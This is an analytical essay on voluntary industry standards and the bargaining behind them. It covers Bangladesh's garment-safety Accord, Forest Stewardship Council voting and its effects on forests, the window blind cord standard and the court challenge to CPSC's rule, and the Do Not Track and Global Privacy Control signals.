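The most worrying estimate, from *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023), is that by 2017 Bangladesh had 28.3% fewer garment workers than it would have had without the disaster and its aftermath. The paper compared Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of comparison cases. In an industry of about 4 million people, the estimate implies roughly 1.6 million missing jobs. Bossavie and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in total garment employment, so most of the loss would have to be growth that never happened. The estimate also includes the effects of the higher minimum wage, Western governments' withdrawal of trade benefits, and the damage the collapse did to the country's reputation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety programmes.

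### Factory owners, the courts and the successor agreements

Factory owners' main complaint was that they paid for safety and buyers did not reward them. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) partly supports this complaint. It compared 179 firms in the two programmes with 143 outside them and found that labour productivity rose but profits and access to markets did not. Ahsan and Iqbal think the threat of lost orders worked well but warn that buyers could use the same power to push prices down. The Accord's clause on affordable terms was meant to prevent this, though the two arbitration cases suggest that unions had to fight to have it enforced.

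Owners also resisted safety committees because they saw them as a step towards collective bargaining. Boudreau found no sign of a large fall in productivity, which addresses owners' concern about cost but not their concern about workers gaining power.

A third objection was that foreign companies and unions were policing Bangladeshi factories. The government said its own inspectors could take over, although it had far too few. In 2018, after a legal challenge by a supplier, the High Court ordered the Accord to stop operating in the country that November. The Accord stayed open while it appealed. In May 2019, after it agreed with the manufacturers' association to hand over to a local body, the Supreme Court gave it another 281 working days. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020. Brands, factory owners and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board, so owners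 gained a vote and the unions' share fell from a half to a third.

The contract with brands survived separately. As it neared expiry in 2021, brands and factory owners wanted a replacement that was not legally binding, but the unions refused to endorse one, according to Inside Retail's *A new accord to protect garment workers is in effect* (2021). The brands gave way that August, eight years after the disaster. They evidently still wanted the unions' signature, perhaps because a scheme without it would have looked like the audits that had failed at Rana Plaza.

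The agreement has since spread to Pakistan, and by September 2026 it had 300 signatories across the two countries, according to the International Accord. Brands can still leave. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord on Rana Plaza* (2026) reports that Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP did not renew their commitment to the Pakistan programme in 2026. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (2026), general secretary Atle Høie asks whether brands will use the renewal talks to weaken the agreement.

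## The Forest Stewardship Council: equal votes for industry and campaigners

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets rules for logging and licenses a label for wood that meets them. Environmental and social campaigners have two-thirds of the votes on those rules. The FSC relies on logging companies to volunteer, whereas the Bangladesh Accord held brands to their promises with a binding contract.

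Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on how to stop deforestation. The following year, businesses, environmentalists and community leaders held FSC's first assembly in Toronto, according to FSC US's *Our History*. *Notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott 2021), a memoir by FSC's first director, traces the idea to 1987–1990 and mentions Friends of the Earth and a small timber business, the Ecological Trading Company.

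Some campaigners had been calling for boycotts of forest products. FSC's founders thought boycotts could backfire, because an owner who can't sell timber has less reason to keep the forest and may clear it for cattle or crops. They wanted a label that would reward careful logging instead.

### Why firms wanted the label

After Rio, logging companies had little reason to fear an international law, so campaigners put pressure on them through retailers. In 1999, after a two-year campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, the American chain Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to prefer certified wood. A chain that size has a reputation to protect and can pass the demand on to its suppliers.

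Individual shoppers had less reason to push for certified wood. A shopper who buys a certified plank pays the whole premium but shares the benefit with everyone who values the forest, so Olson's argument about lobbying applies to shoppers too.

Mexico's certification history also suggests that the label alone earned forest owners little. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) reports that owners in the northern state of Durango wanted certificates to sell to Europe. In the south, government agencies offered incentives for certification, partly because they lacked the staff to enforce forest law. At least 100 Mexican forests had obtained certificates since 1996, but only 48 still had one in 2015. If buyers had been paying a large premium, fewer owners would presumably have let their certificates lapse.

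### How the three chambers vote

FSC has more than 1,000 members, both organisations and individuals, and each joins an economic, social or environmental chamber. According to FSC, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the global North and South. Under the voting rules FSC published for its 2022 assembly, a motion needs more than half the votes in every chamber and two-thirds overall. The table applies these rules to four imaginary motions.

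| Economic chamber in favour | Social chamber in favour | Environmental chamber in favour | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100% | 100% | 82% | Fails |
| 100% | 100% | 45% | 82% | Fails |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails |
| 55% | 75% | 75% | 68% | Passes |

Two chambers therefore cannot outvote the third. If every member votes, the Northern half of the economic chamber can block any motion by itself with only a sixth of all the votes, because the other half alone is not a majority of the chamber.

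Like the formal standards bodies, FSC aims for consensus. But under its statutes, a two-thirds vote counts as proof that there is no sustained opposition, so a few members can't hold up a decision indefinitely.

A veto protects the rules already in force, because environmentalists can stop firms from weakening a standard and firms can stop environmentalists from tightening it. Firms can also give up the label and keep selling timber, an option campaigners lack.

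### Who checks the forest

FSC has ten principles on matters such as obeying the law, workers' and Indigenous people's rights, and protecting valuable habitats. The principles are divided into 57 more detailed criteria (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025, *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*). National standards turn these criteria into local tests. For example, a criterion on protecting water might become a minimum distance between logging and a stream.

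FSC leaves inspections to independent certification companies that it accredits. They audit a forest before issuing a certificate and every year during the certificate's five-year term. Auditors send the owner "corrective action requests" listing what must change, and an owner who is slow to comply can lose the certificate. FSC suspended five certificates in the Peruvian Amazon between 2009 and 2014, according to *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

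Sawmills, manufacturers and traders need a separate certificate, so that auditors can trace wood from the forest to the shop. Some labelled products mix wood from certified forests with approved kinds of uncertified wood.

The forest owner chooses and pays the auditor, which is the system's weak point. An auditor who refuses a certificate, or keeps asking for expensive changes, may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Many findings are judgement calls, and even an honest auditor has a financial reason to give the owner the benefit of the doubt. The Accord avoided this problem by having a committee appoint the inspector and all the brands share the cost.

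FSC's main safeguard is to check the auditors. It describes itself as the only forest certification system with its own integrated programme for doing so. These checks give certification companies a reason not to be too lenient, but the companies still depend on forest owners for their fees.

Blackman and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 1,000 requests that auditors made to 35 Mexican forests. Most of the requests concerned minor procedural matters. Another study, of 129 forests in 21 countries, found that most requests called for substantial changes on the ground. Neither study can show whether auditors are too lenient, because an auditor may ask for little when a forest is already well run.

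### Competing labels

Certification is expensive for firms whose practices fall short of FSC's standards. In Peru, FSC expects companies to put workers on the payroll with health benefits, which Rico-Straffon and colleagues say is uncommon in uncertified concessions (areas of state forest that a company may log). Many firms therefore wanted a cheaper label.

The American forest industry's trade association started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European forestry associations founded PEFC in 1999. National bodies write the standards that PEFC endorses. Dröge and colleagues note that this lets countries adapt the rules to local conditions but can also produce weaker requirements that reflect what the industry already does. Many voting members of PEFC's assembly are closely aligned with industry.

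PEFC's approach brought more forest under certification. In 2019 it covered 320 million hectares, or 7.9% of the world's forest, compared with about 200 million hectares, or 5%, for FSC. On those figures, PEFC would do more good overall if its improvement per hectare were more than five-eighths of FSC's (200 ÷ 320). FSC now reports over 150 million certified hectares, a fall partly due to its decision to stop certifying in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

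The cheaper PEFC label weakens the campaigners' votes, because firms can switch to it and still show customers a certificate if campaigners make FSC's rules too strict. But competition can also raise the weaker standard, and Dröge and colleagues cite research that found the two schemes had converged somewhat.

FSC therefore had outside checks, a sanction and campaigners with real voting power. Firms gained from joining if their customers insisted on the label. But FSC had no credible threat of law behind it and covered only a small part of the world's forest. About 85% of certified forest, counting both schemes, is in Europe and North America, although concern about tropical deforestation inspired certification.

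### Does certification save forests?

As with Responsible Care, firms choose whether to join, but here simply comparing certified and uncertified forests would make the scheme look more effective than it is, because well-run forests are the easiest to certify. Better studies match each certified area with a similar uncertified one and compare what happened to both. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) does this for villages on Borneo, and *Inviting oversight* (Rana and Sills, 2024) does it for small patches of forest in two Brazilian states.

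| Study | Place and years | Certified sample | Effect on forest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miteva and colleagues | Indonesian Borneo, 2000–2008 | 67 villages overlapping four concessions | 5 percentage points less, significant only at the 10% level |
| Blackman and colleagues | Mexico, 2001–2012 | 64 forests | No significant effect |
| Rico-Straffon and colleagues | Peruvian Amazon, 2002–2018 | 34 of 525 concessions | No significant effect |
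| Rana and Sills | Pará and Rondônia, Brazil, 2001–2019 | Patches of certified forest | Less likely, but not consistently across regions |

The Indonesian result is less secure than it looks. Miteva and colleagues compared the change in forest cover before certification (2000–2006) with the change afterwards (2006–2008), but their published formula doesn't adjust for the first period being three times as long. Suppose certified villages lost 2 points of forest cover every year and other villages lost 1. Certified villages would lose 12 points in the first period and 4 in the second, a difference of 8. The others would lose 6 and then 2, a difference of 4. The formula would therefore show certification saving 4 points of forest, even though neither group's yearly loss had changed. If the certified villages had been losing forest more slowly than the others, the formula would understate the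 benefit of certification. The villages also belong to only four concessions, so one unusually good company could account for much of the result.

In Mexico, the 2015 draft estimated slightly more clearing in certified forests, but the difference was well within the margin of error. *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018), the published version, also found no significant effect. This doesn't prove that certification did nothing, because the plausible range in the draft's matched sample runs from roughly a quarter less clearing to 80% more. There was also little clearing to prevent, since the forests were losing only about 0.1% of their area a year and early promoters of certification had concentrated on forests that were already well managed.

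In *When do extraction rights help forests?*, Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated their Peruvian study with different satellite data and again found that certification reduced neither deforestation nor degradation, the gradual thinning of forest.

Dröge and colleagues studied more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant link between forest loss and the share of forest certified by either FSC or PEFC. However, an effect on certified land may not show up in national figures. If certification cut losses by a fifth on certified land, and that land was 5% of a country's forest, national losses would fall by only 1%. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of fires, storms and ordinary harvests.

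FSC certification may do more for animals than for tree cover. For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues placed camera traps at 474 locations in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, in seven certified concessions and seven similar uncertified ones nearby. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions, and forest elephants 2.5 times as often. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out patrols.

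The researchers had no counts from before certification, so the certified concessions may have had more animals to begin with. But the explanation is plausible. FSC allows logging, and companies in these forests take only selected trees, so satellite images of tree cover can miss much of what the rules are meant to change.

*Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025), a systematic review, found only five rigorous studies of environmental certification, including one about coffee. Because the studies were so few and measured outcomes in incompatible ways, the review could not combine them into an overall estimate.

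### Critics and defenders

Greenpeace International left FSC in 2018, arguing that the organisation applied its standards unevenly and gave forests too little protection where governments were weak. FSC, by contrast, cites the Brazilian study as evidence that certification can be particularly powerful where governance is weaker and the pressure to clear land is high.

The Peruvian evidence makes FSC's claim hard to accept as a general rule. About 60% of the timber that Peru's forest inspectors examined was illegal, so outside auditors should have had plenty to improve, yet certification made no measurable difference to forest loss. Brazil may differ because its government watches deforestation more closely, which would give an auditor's warning more force, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

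MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that studies corporate accountability, made a broader attack in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which examined 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives, including FSC, PEFC and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. The research began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in 2010. Over the next decade the researchers interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, and observed meetings. They concluded that such initiatives can help companies and campaigners learn from each other but do not reliably protect people from abuse.

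The evidence on how these initiatives work is fairly damning. Among those that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, only 13% included people from the affected populations. Most initiatives did not require unannounced audits, and almost a third had no complaints procedure. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

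MSI Integrity also argues that equal votes don't give campaigners equal power. Campaigners have less money than companies and must agree on a position among themselves. They also need industry's support for any major reform, so companies that prefer the existing rules can keep them in place by doing nothing.

The study is weaker evidence about FSC in particular. It examines human rights rather than forests, and it mostly judges initiatives by their procedures. MSI Integrity acknowledges that its conclusions may not apply equally to every initiative. The complaint about excluding affected people fits FSC less well than most, because FSC has Indigenous organisations among its members and a permanent committee of Indigenous people. MSI Integrity also describes the outside research on whether forestry and farming schemes work as mixed and inconclusive.

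Defenders can also point out that FSC began because governments had failed to act, so without it there may have been no standard. MSI Integrity replies that governments should take a voluntary scheme as a sign of a gap in the law that they still need to fill.

Such laws might reduce deforestation substantially. Governments in the Congo Basin require logging companies to have a forest management plan, and *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation* found 74% less deforestation between 2000 and 2010 in concessions with an approved plan than in those without. However, the companies that obtained approval may already have been better run, and many concessions had no approved plan despite the law.

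## Window blind cords: a voluntary standard under a changing threat

Campaigners in the Forest Stewardship Council can block a rule, but they have no law to fall back on. By contrast, American groups that wanted safer window blinds had seats but no veto on the committee that wrote the industry's standard, though a federal regulator could impose a rule on the makers. The likelihood of a federal rule rose and fell over more than 25 years, while the product, the makers and the committee stayed much the same.

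### The hazard and the price of removing it

A child with a blind cord around the neck can lose consciousness within 15 seconds and die in two or three minutes, often silently. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates window blinds. Its *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) lists 100 deaths and 109 near-misses among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2021. Staff found these cases in newspaper clippings, complaints, death certificates and hospital reports, so the true number may be higher.

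The remedy is to have no cord within reach. On a cordless blind, the user raises or lowers the bottom rail by hand. CPSC estimated that the change would add between nothing and about $35 to the cost of each made-to-order product. For a vinyl or metal blind priced at about $37, its low estimate was $3.03. A household with 12 of these blinds would pay about $36 more, roughly once a decade. CPSC's headline figure of $24 is lower because it subtracts the value of the injuries avoided.

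Unlike the neighbours who breathe wood smoke, many of the children at risk from cords live with the person who buys the blind. But research for CPSC found that parents and other carers did not realise how quickly a cord can kill. Blinds also stay up when a family moves out, so the next tenant's child may face a danger that the buyer never considered.

### When the law prefers the industry's own standard

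Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply substantially. For blinds, the voluntary standard comes from the makers' trade body, the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA). WCMA is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), whose system also includes a committee on frontier AI risk.

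This deference changes what each side can expect if talks fail. In the earlier example, a law would require 100 units of protection. Suppose the regulator would accept 60 as adequate, which would cost firms 48 to provide voluntarily. If the law has a 90% chance of passing, firms expect to pay 90 without a standard, so they adopt the 60 units. That removes the threat of a law, so they have no reason to offer more, though without the deference rule they would have accepted up to 112.5 units. If the law has only a 30% chance, firms expect to pay 30, less than the 48 for a voluntary standard, and would rather wait.

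If consumer groups walk out, the association can still publish its standard. The groups must then persuade CPSC that the standard is inadequate, and CPSC must also show that the benefits of its own rule bear a reasonable relationship to the costs.

WCMA's *Comments on CPSC-2013-0028* (2022) defends the voluntary system by arguing that the association can update a standard faster than an agency can amend a regulation, and at less public expense. These are advantages only if manufacturers keep updating the standard.

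### Partial fixes and a walkout

The association did revise its standard often, as the table shows.

| Version | Main change | Federal rulemaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | No pull cords ending in a loop; a device to hold continuous loops taut | None |
| 2002 | Stops that limit how far a child can pull out the inner cords | None |
| 2007 | Blind partly unusable unless the buyer installs the tension device | None |
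| 2009–10 | New limits and tests, especially for Roman shades | None |
| 2012 | Durability tests for safety devices; more warnings | None |
| 2018 | Ready-made blinds: no cord, an inaccessible cord, or one of 8 inches at most | Open since 2015 |
| 2022, in effect from June 2024 | Made-to-order blinds: no free-hanging cords, but some loops still allowed | Proposed and final rules in 2022 |

In 2001 and 2002, CPSC staff asked the association to ban free-hanging cords longer than the distance around a baby's neck, according to the history in CPSC's January 2022 proposed rule (CPSC 2022). The 2002 version of the standard added the inner cord stops that staff had also requested, but still allowed long pull cords. The association knew of the danger. CPSC's *Window Blind Cords* (2008) describes a joint project in which staff and the association reviewed 79 investigations of fatal incidents from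 1996 to 2002.

In June 2010 regulators from the US, Canada and the European Union urged WCMA to eliminate the hazard. WCMA set up a steering committee and six working groups, and promised a draft by the end of October 2011. Consumer groups joined the steering committee but left on 1 September 2011. Their statement, *Consumer Groups Walk Out of Failed Window Covering Standards Process* (Kaiser, Weintraub and colleagues, 2011), said that WCMA had ignored their recommendations and had not shared research it commissioned for the standard. The groups no longer wanted to "give legitimacy" to the process.

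The association continued the revision after the groups left. It put its draft to a vote that December and approved the new version in November 2012, still without a limit on cord length. The groups kept campaigning outside the committee. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter Urging Members of the House of Representatives* (2012) asked members not to sign a colleague's letter that, in the groups' view, misrepresented the industry's standards. In May 2013 nine organisations petitioned CPSC for a mandatory standard.

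### Ready-made blinds lose their cords

The threat became more serious in October 2014, when the commissioners voted 5 to 0 to begin a rulemaking (Public Citizen 2014). CPSC published its first formal notice in January 2015. The association had already agreed to reopen the standard in August 2014, while the petition was pending. It proposed that the vast majority of products be cordless or have short or inaccessible cords (WCMA, *Proposed Revision of New Safety Standard*). Product Safety Letter reported that the consumer groups returned to "monitor the discussions" and press for a stronger standard.

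The 2018 version gave CPSC staff what they had first requested 17 years earlier, but only for stock blinds, which are ready-made or nearly so. Customers could still order custom blinds with long cords. The association said that stock products made up about 80% of the market and 75–80% of incidents in which the type of blind was known. CPSC's figures were lower, at 56% of unit sales and 58% of such incidents.

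Stock blinds were also easier to change than custom ones. Most are horizontal blinds in a limited range of sizes, so one design could replace many corded products, whereas custom products come in more than 20 types. Sales of stock products rose after the change, even though some prices doubled. This suggests makers had less to fear than they thought, but shoppers could no longer choose a cheaper corded blind off the shelf.

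Consumer groups won a more graphic warning label for custom blinds, but it probably did little good. CPSC found that at least 16 of the 36 custom products involved in incidents already had a visible warning label, and concluded that labels were unlikely to work.

The Consumer Federation of America (2018) pointed out that the CPSC could not enforce the new standard and warned that shops might sell off their stock of corded blinds cheaply.

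### A stall, then a second push

Progress slowed after the 2018 version was finished. In May 2019 CPSC staff asked the association to extend the stock requirements to some custom blinds. That August the association replied that it had put its next revision on hold because Canada's new regulation used a different test for inner cords. It promised to go ahead with a vote on a test for rigid shrouds, which are hard covers that keep a cord out of reach. A working group that included CPSC staff had finished that test in December 2018. By January 2022 the association had not held the vote.

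The association says it reopened the standard in May 2021, ahead of ANSI's five-year deadline and five months before CPSC staff released their draft rule. But its technical committee didn't meet until November, after the draft came out. CPSC formally proposed the rule in January 2022, and the association put its own revision to a vote in July.

CPSC staff and three consumer organisations voted against the revision, which banned free-hanging cords but still allowed continuous loops on many products and retractable cords that exposed up to 36 inches when pulled. Staff calculated that it could leave as many as 87 of the 209 known incidents unaddressed. The objections led to a second vote, but the association published the standard in December. The association does not limit how many consumer representatives may join its steering committee, but more seats would not have given them a veto. In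 the wood stove talks, by contrast, a single member could have blocked the committee's text.

### The mandatory rule and the court

In November 2022 the commissioners voted 4 to 0 to apply the requirements for stock blinds to custom blinds, a change Consumer Reports (2022) had supported. Makers would have 180 days to comply with the rule. WCMA sued two days after its publication, and in January 2023 a federal appeals court suspended the rule while it heard the case.

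The court set the rule aside that September. Judge Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, gave three main reasons:

- CPSC had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits. The association received only about a third of them, heavily redacted, through freedom of information requests.
- CPSC had estimated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of stock blinds, which are generally cheaper.
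- CPSC had chosen the 180-day deadline on the word of one manufacturer, against 401 other commenters and its own staff, who recommended one or two years.

The complaint about evidence resembles the one consumer groups had made in 2011, when the association was the side withholding research.

Pan also upheld CPSC's finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate, and accepted that the agency could aim to eliminate the risk rather than reduce it. So makers can't count on CPSC deferring to a voluntary standard just because it has made their products somewhat safer. In the worked example, CPSC could set the adequate level at 100 instead of 60.

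The costs are a bigger obstacle to a new rule. CPSC had estimated benefits of $23 million a year, or about two lives at its standard value of $10.5 million each, against costs of $54 million to $129 million. Tripling the value of a child's life would raise the benefits to about $69 million, which exceeds only the lower cost estimate. Using the correct prices would raise both cost estimates. CPSC argued that the benefits also include sparing parents grief and guilt, which it had not priced, but the association's objection to the cost was serious.

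Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) noted that CPSC could fix the faults and issue another rule. The agency still issues mandatory standards for other products, such as one for water beads that took effect in March 2026 (CPSC, 2026). The association's weaker standard for custom blinds took effect in June 2024, even though the court had vacated the competing rule.

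The case did not cover a companion rule in which CPSC (2022) declared long, accessible cords on stock blinds a "substantial product hazard". That declaration made the main achievement of the 2018 standard enforceable. Custom blinds are still not subject to a comparable sanction or routine independent checks. WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* says that firms in the industry have always treated WCMA's standard as mandatory, and CPSC agrees that they substantially comply. Coverage was therefore good, and makers gained by avoiding a stricter rule, but the consumer groups' leverage depended almost entirely on CPSC.

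### What else changed

The association said in 2022 that technology had advanced enough since 2018 to remove free-hanging cords from custom blinds. SelectBlinds, an online retailer, had already made its stock and custom ranges cordless by March 2016, according to MRO Magazine's *SelectBlinds.com Responds to WCMA’s June 29 Statement*. But a retailer can turn away difficult orders, while an industry standard also has to cover heavy wooden blinds, very wide windows and customers who can't reach the bottom rail.

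Makers also faced legal and financial pressure. From 2009 they carried out 42 recalls covering more than 28 million products. A law firm was among the nine petitioners in 2013. Makers may have worried about damages claims, though it's hard to say how much this influenced the standard. Canada's regulation, in force since May 2022, also covers custom blinds, so firms that sell in both countries had to redesign some products anyway.

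The biggest changes came while CPSC was working on a rule. Between those periods, the association left a finished test for rigid shrouds without a vote for three years. Better technology and the fear of lawsuits would probably have produced steadier progress. This pattern fits the bargaining theory well, although Canada's deadline may explain part of the activity in 2021 and 2022.

### Have fewer children died?

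CPSC recorded 41 deaths from 2009 to 2013, another 41 from 2014 to 2018, and 18 from 2019 to 2021. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 25 deaths in three years, and 18 or fewer would occur by chance about one time in ten. Late reports may also raise the recent count to the expected level. CPSC had counted three deaths for 2020 when it issued its January 2022 proposal, and eight by that November.

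CPSC identified 23 incidents involving custom blinds in 2009–2012 and two in 2018–2021. The association points to a clear fall in these incidents, but in the later period CPSC staff could not tell the type of blind in 38 of 41 incidents, so the drop may only mean that they had less information.

Even a perfect standard would take years to show up in these figures, because families keep their old blinds. If a tenth of blinds are replaced each year and stock products account for 58% of the danger, the 2018 standard would have prevented only about two deaths by the end of 2021.

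## Do Not Track and facial recognition: talks that failed

Consumer groups that walked out of the window blind talks in 2011 could still petition a regulator with the power to write a rule, but the American privacy groups that negotiated with technology companies over the next few years had no such regulator. Talks about a browser signal called Do Not Track ended without a working standard. Talks about facial recognition produced a text only after the privacy groups had left.

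### What the signal asked of advertisers

Many web pages carry code from advertising companies. The code can put a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, in a visitor's browser. It can read the cookie again when the browser opens another site that uses the same company. The company builds a profile of the person's interests and uses it to choose which adverts to show.

In 2007 ten consumer groups proposed a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telephone sales. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) describes the simpler approach that browser makers later chose. A user ticks a box, and the browser adds a short message to every request it sends, asking the companies that receive it not to track the user. The message doesn't block anything, so a company can ignore it and keep tracking.

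The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, backed the idea of Do Not Track in December 2010, and lawmakers introduced several bills on it. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog thought the bills and the publicity had prompted the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, to act. W3C's working group first met in September 2011. It had to define the signal and what a company must do when it received one.

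Do Not Track's prospects looked good in February 2012, when the major browser makers agreed at a White House event to build in the signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, said it expected to add browser signals to its own opt-out scheme within nine months.

### Microsoft's default

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal unless the user turned it off. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not do this, but Microsoft confirmed its decision in August. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed considered the decision a disaster for the talks, though they appear to have interviewed only about six people.

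The default mattered because the cost to advertisers depended on how many people sent the signal. Fewer than 2 million Americans, under 1% of the population, had used the DAA's own opt-out by April 2013. Suppose, for illustration, that an advertising company loses 40% of its revenue from each user it can no longer profile. It would lose 0.4% of its total revenue if 1% of users opted out, 10% if 25% did, and 20% if half did.

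By July 2013, between 20% and 25% of users were sending the Do Not Track signal, according to an advertising industry lawyer cited in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013). He expected the share to approach 50% soon. He said his members had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable".

In *Do-Not-Track as Default*, Fairfield (2013) made a reasonable case for Microsoft's choice, arguing that switching the signal on by default was the most effective way to give users the privacy they wanted. Advertisers replied, also reasonably, that a signal the user never chose is weak evidence of what that user wants. One participant told Tene and Hughes that Microsoft was seeking an advantage over Google and other competitors.

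The default raised the cost to advertisers of agreeing but not of refusing, because they could still ignore the signal. In February 2013, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced that its browser would block third-party cookies automatically, which would cost advertisers money whether or not they signed an agreement. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher in the group, recalled that the industry hinted at concessions when browser makers seemed ready to take technical measures. A private company can therefore supply some of the threat that usually comes from government.

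### What counts as tracking

The two sides came closest to a deal in May 2013. The DAA's lawyer presented a draft framework under which ignoring the signal would have broken the DAA's code of conduct. In exchange, browsers would leave the signal off by default and not offer it during installation. But many participants doubted that anyone could ensure that only users switched it on, since antivirus software and Wi-Fi routers could add it too. Advertisers then offered less, assuming that a large share of users would send the signal.

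By July the group had two rival texts. Peter Swire, a law professor who co-chaired the group, had drafted one in June. It defined tracking as keeping or using data after a page had loaded, if the data could be linked to a particular user or device. The DAA's definition covered only records of which sites or pages the user had visited.

| After receiving the signal, could an advertising company... | Swire's June draft | DAA's text |
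|---|---|---|
| keep a list of the pages a user visited, to target adverts? | No | No |
| keep a score for the user's interests, linked to a cookie? | No | Yes |
| choose adverts using that score? | No | Yes |
| keep some page records for permitted uses such as security? | Yes | Yes |

A Yahoo representative gave the example of a cookie with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. Under the DAA's text, a company could keep those scores and use them for advertising as long as it deleted the addresses of the pages they were based on. Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair, objected that this would restrict companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out did.

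The co-chairs chose the June draft as the basis for further work. Even that draft would have let companies keep detailed records for purposes such as preventing fraud, and some companies wanted to keep them for years. The disagreement was therefore more about what companies could do with data than about whether they could collect it.

### The advertisers leave

The DAA left the group on 17 September 2013. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote that after more than two years the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent. He argued that W3C was suited to technical questions rather than public policy, and accused Swire of abandoning its procedures. He pointed to the DAA's own scheme, in which more than a trillion adverts a month carried an icon offering information and an opt-out.

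Swire (2013), who had already resigned as co-chair, replied the same day. He said the group had spent more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposed change. The co-chairs had explained their decision in about 40 pages. He thought that people who lose on substance often blame the procedure, and that no standard could win active support from both sides.

Some privacy advocates agreed with the DAA about the process. Mayer had complained of "the absence of process" and resigned before the DAA withdrew. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* puts more of the blame on the DAA, arguing that the working group could have finished a year earlier if the big advertising companies had wanted it to.

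Some other advertising associations stayed, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, and Microsoft wanted to continue. Associations Now (2014) reports that the DAA asked W3C to drop the project in 2014. By then the threat of a federal law had faded. Tene and Hughes saw no end to the long American debate over a general privacy law, and Congress passed no Do Not Track bill while the group existed.

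By June 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal (W3C, *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, 2018), but few companies acted on it. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the signal from its Safari browser the next month. The setting could even harm privacy slightly, because a company can combine it with other browser details to recognise a user without cookies (University of Oxford, 2020).

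### The same idea with a law behind it

In October 2020 a coalition that included Consumer Reports launched Global Privacy Control, a similar signal that a browser sends to every site. The main difference is that California law requires businesses to obey it.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell a business not to sell or share their personal information. It defines "sharing" as disclosing the information for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites. The state's rules treat an opt-out signal as a valid request, equivalent to clicking a link on the site, according to the National Law Review's *California Signals a New Era of Privacy Enforcement* (2026). The law settles a version of the question that W3C's group could not, without needing advertisers to agree.

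California's first enforcement case over such signals was against the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, according to Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control In The Spotlight* (2025). The later cases in the table come from Mondaq's *California's Record-Setting Enforcement Signals Heightened Privacy Oversight* (2026) and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026).

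| Company | Date | Payment | Alleged failure involving the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | 2022 | $1.2 million | Did not honour it |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied it to one device, not the whole account |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Did not honour it |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Did not honour it for part of the period |
| Filson | November 2026 | $217,987, reduced because it could not pay more | Did not honour it |
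| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986, plus $150,000 to Minnesota | Some trackers did not process it |

These are modest sums for the largest companies. Suppose a company loses $200,000 a year in advertising value by honouring the signal, and faces a 5% chance each year of a $3 million fine if it ignores the signal. The expected fine is $150,000 a year, so a company that cared only about money would ignore the signal.

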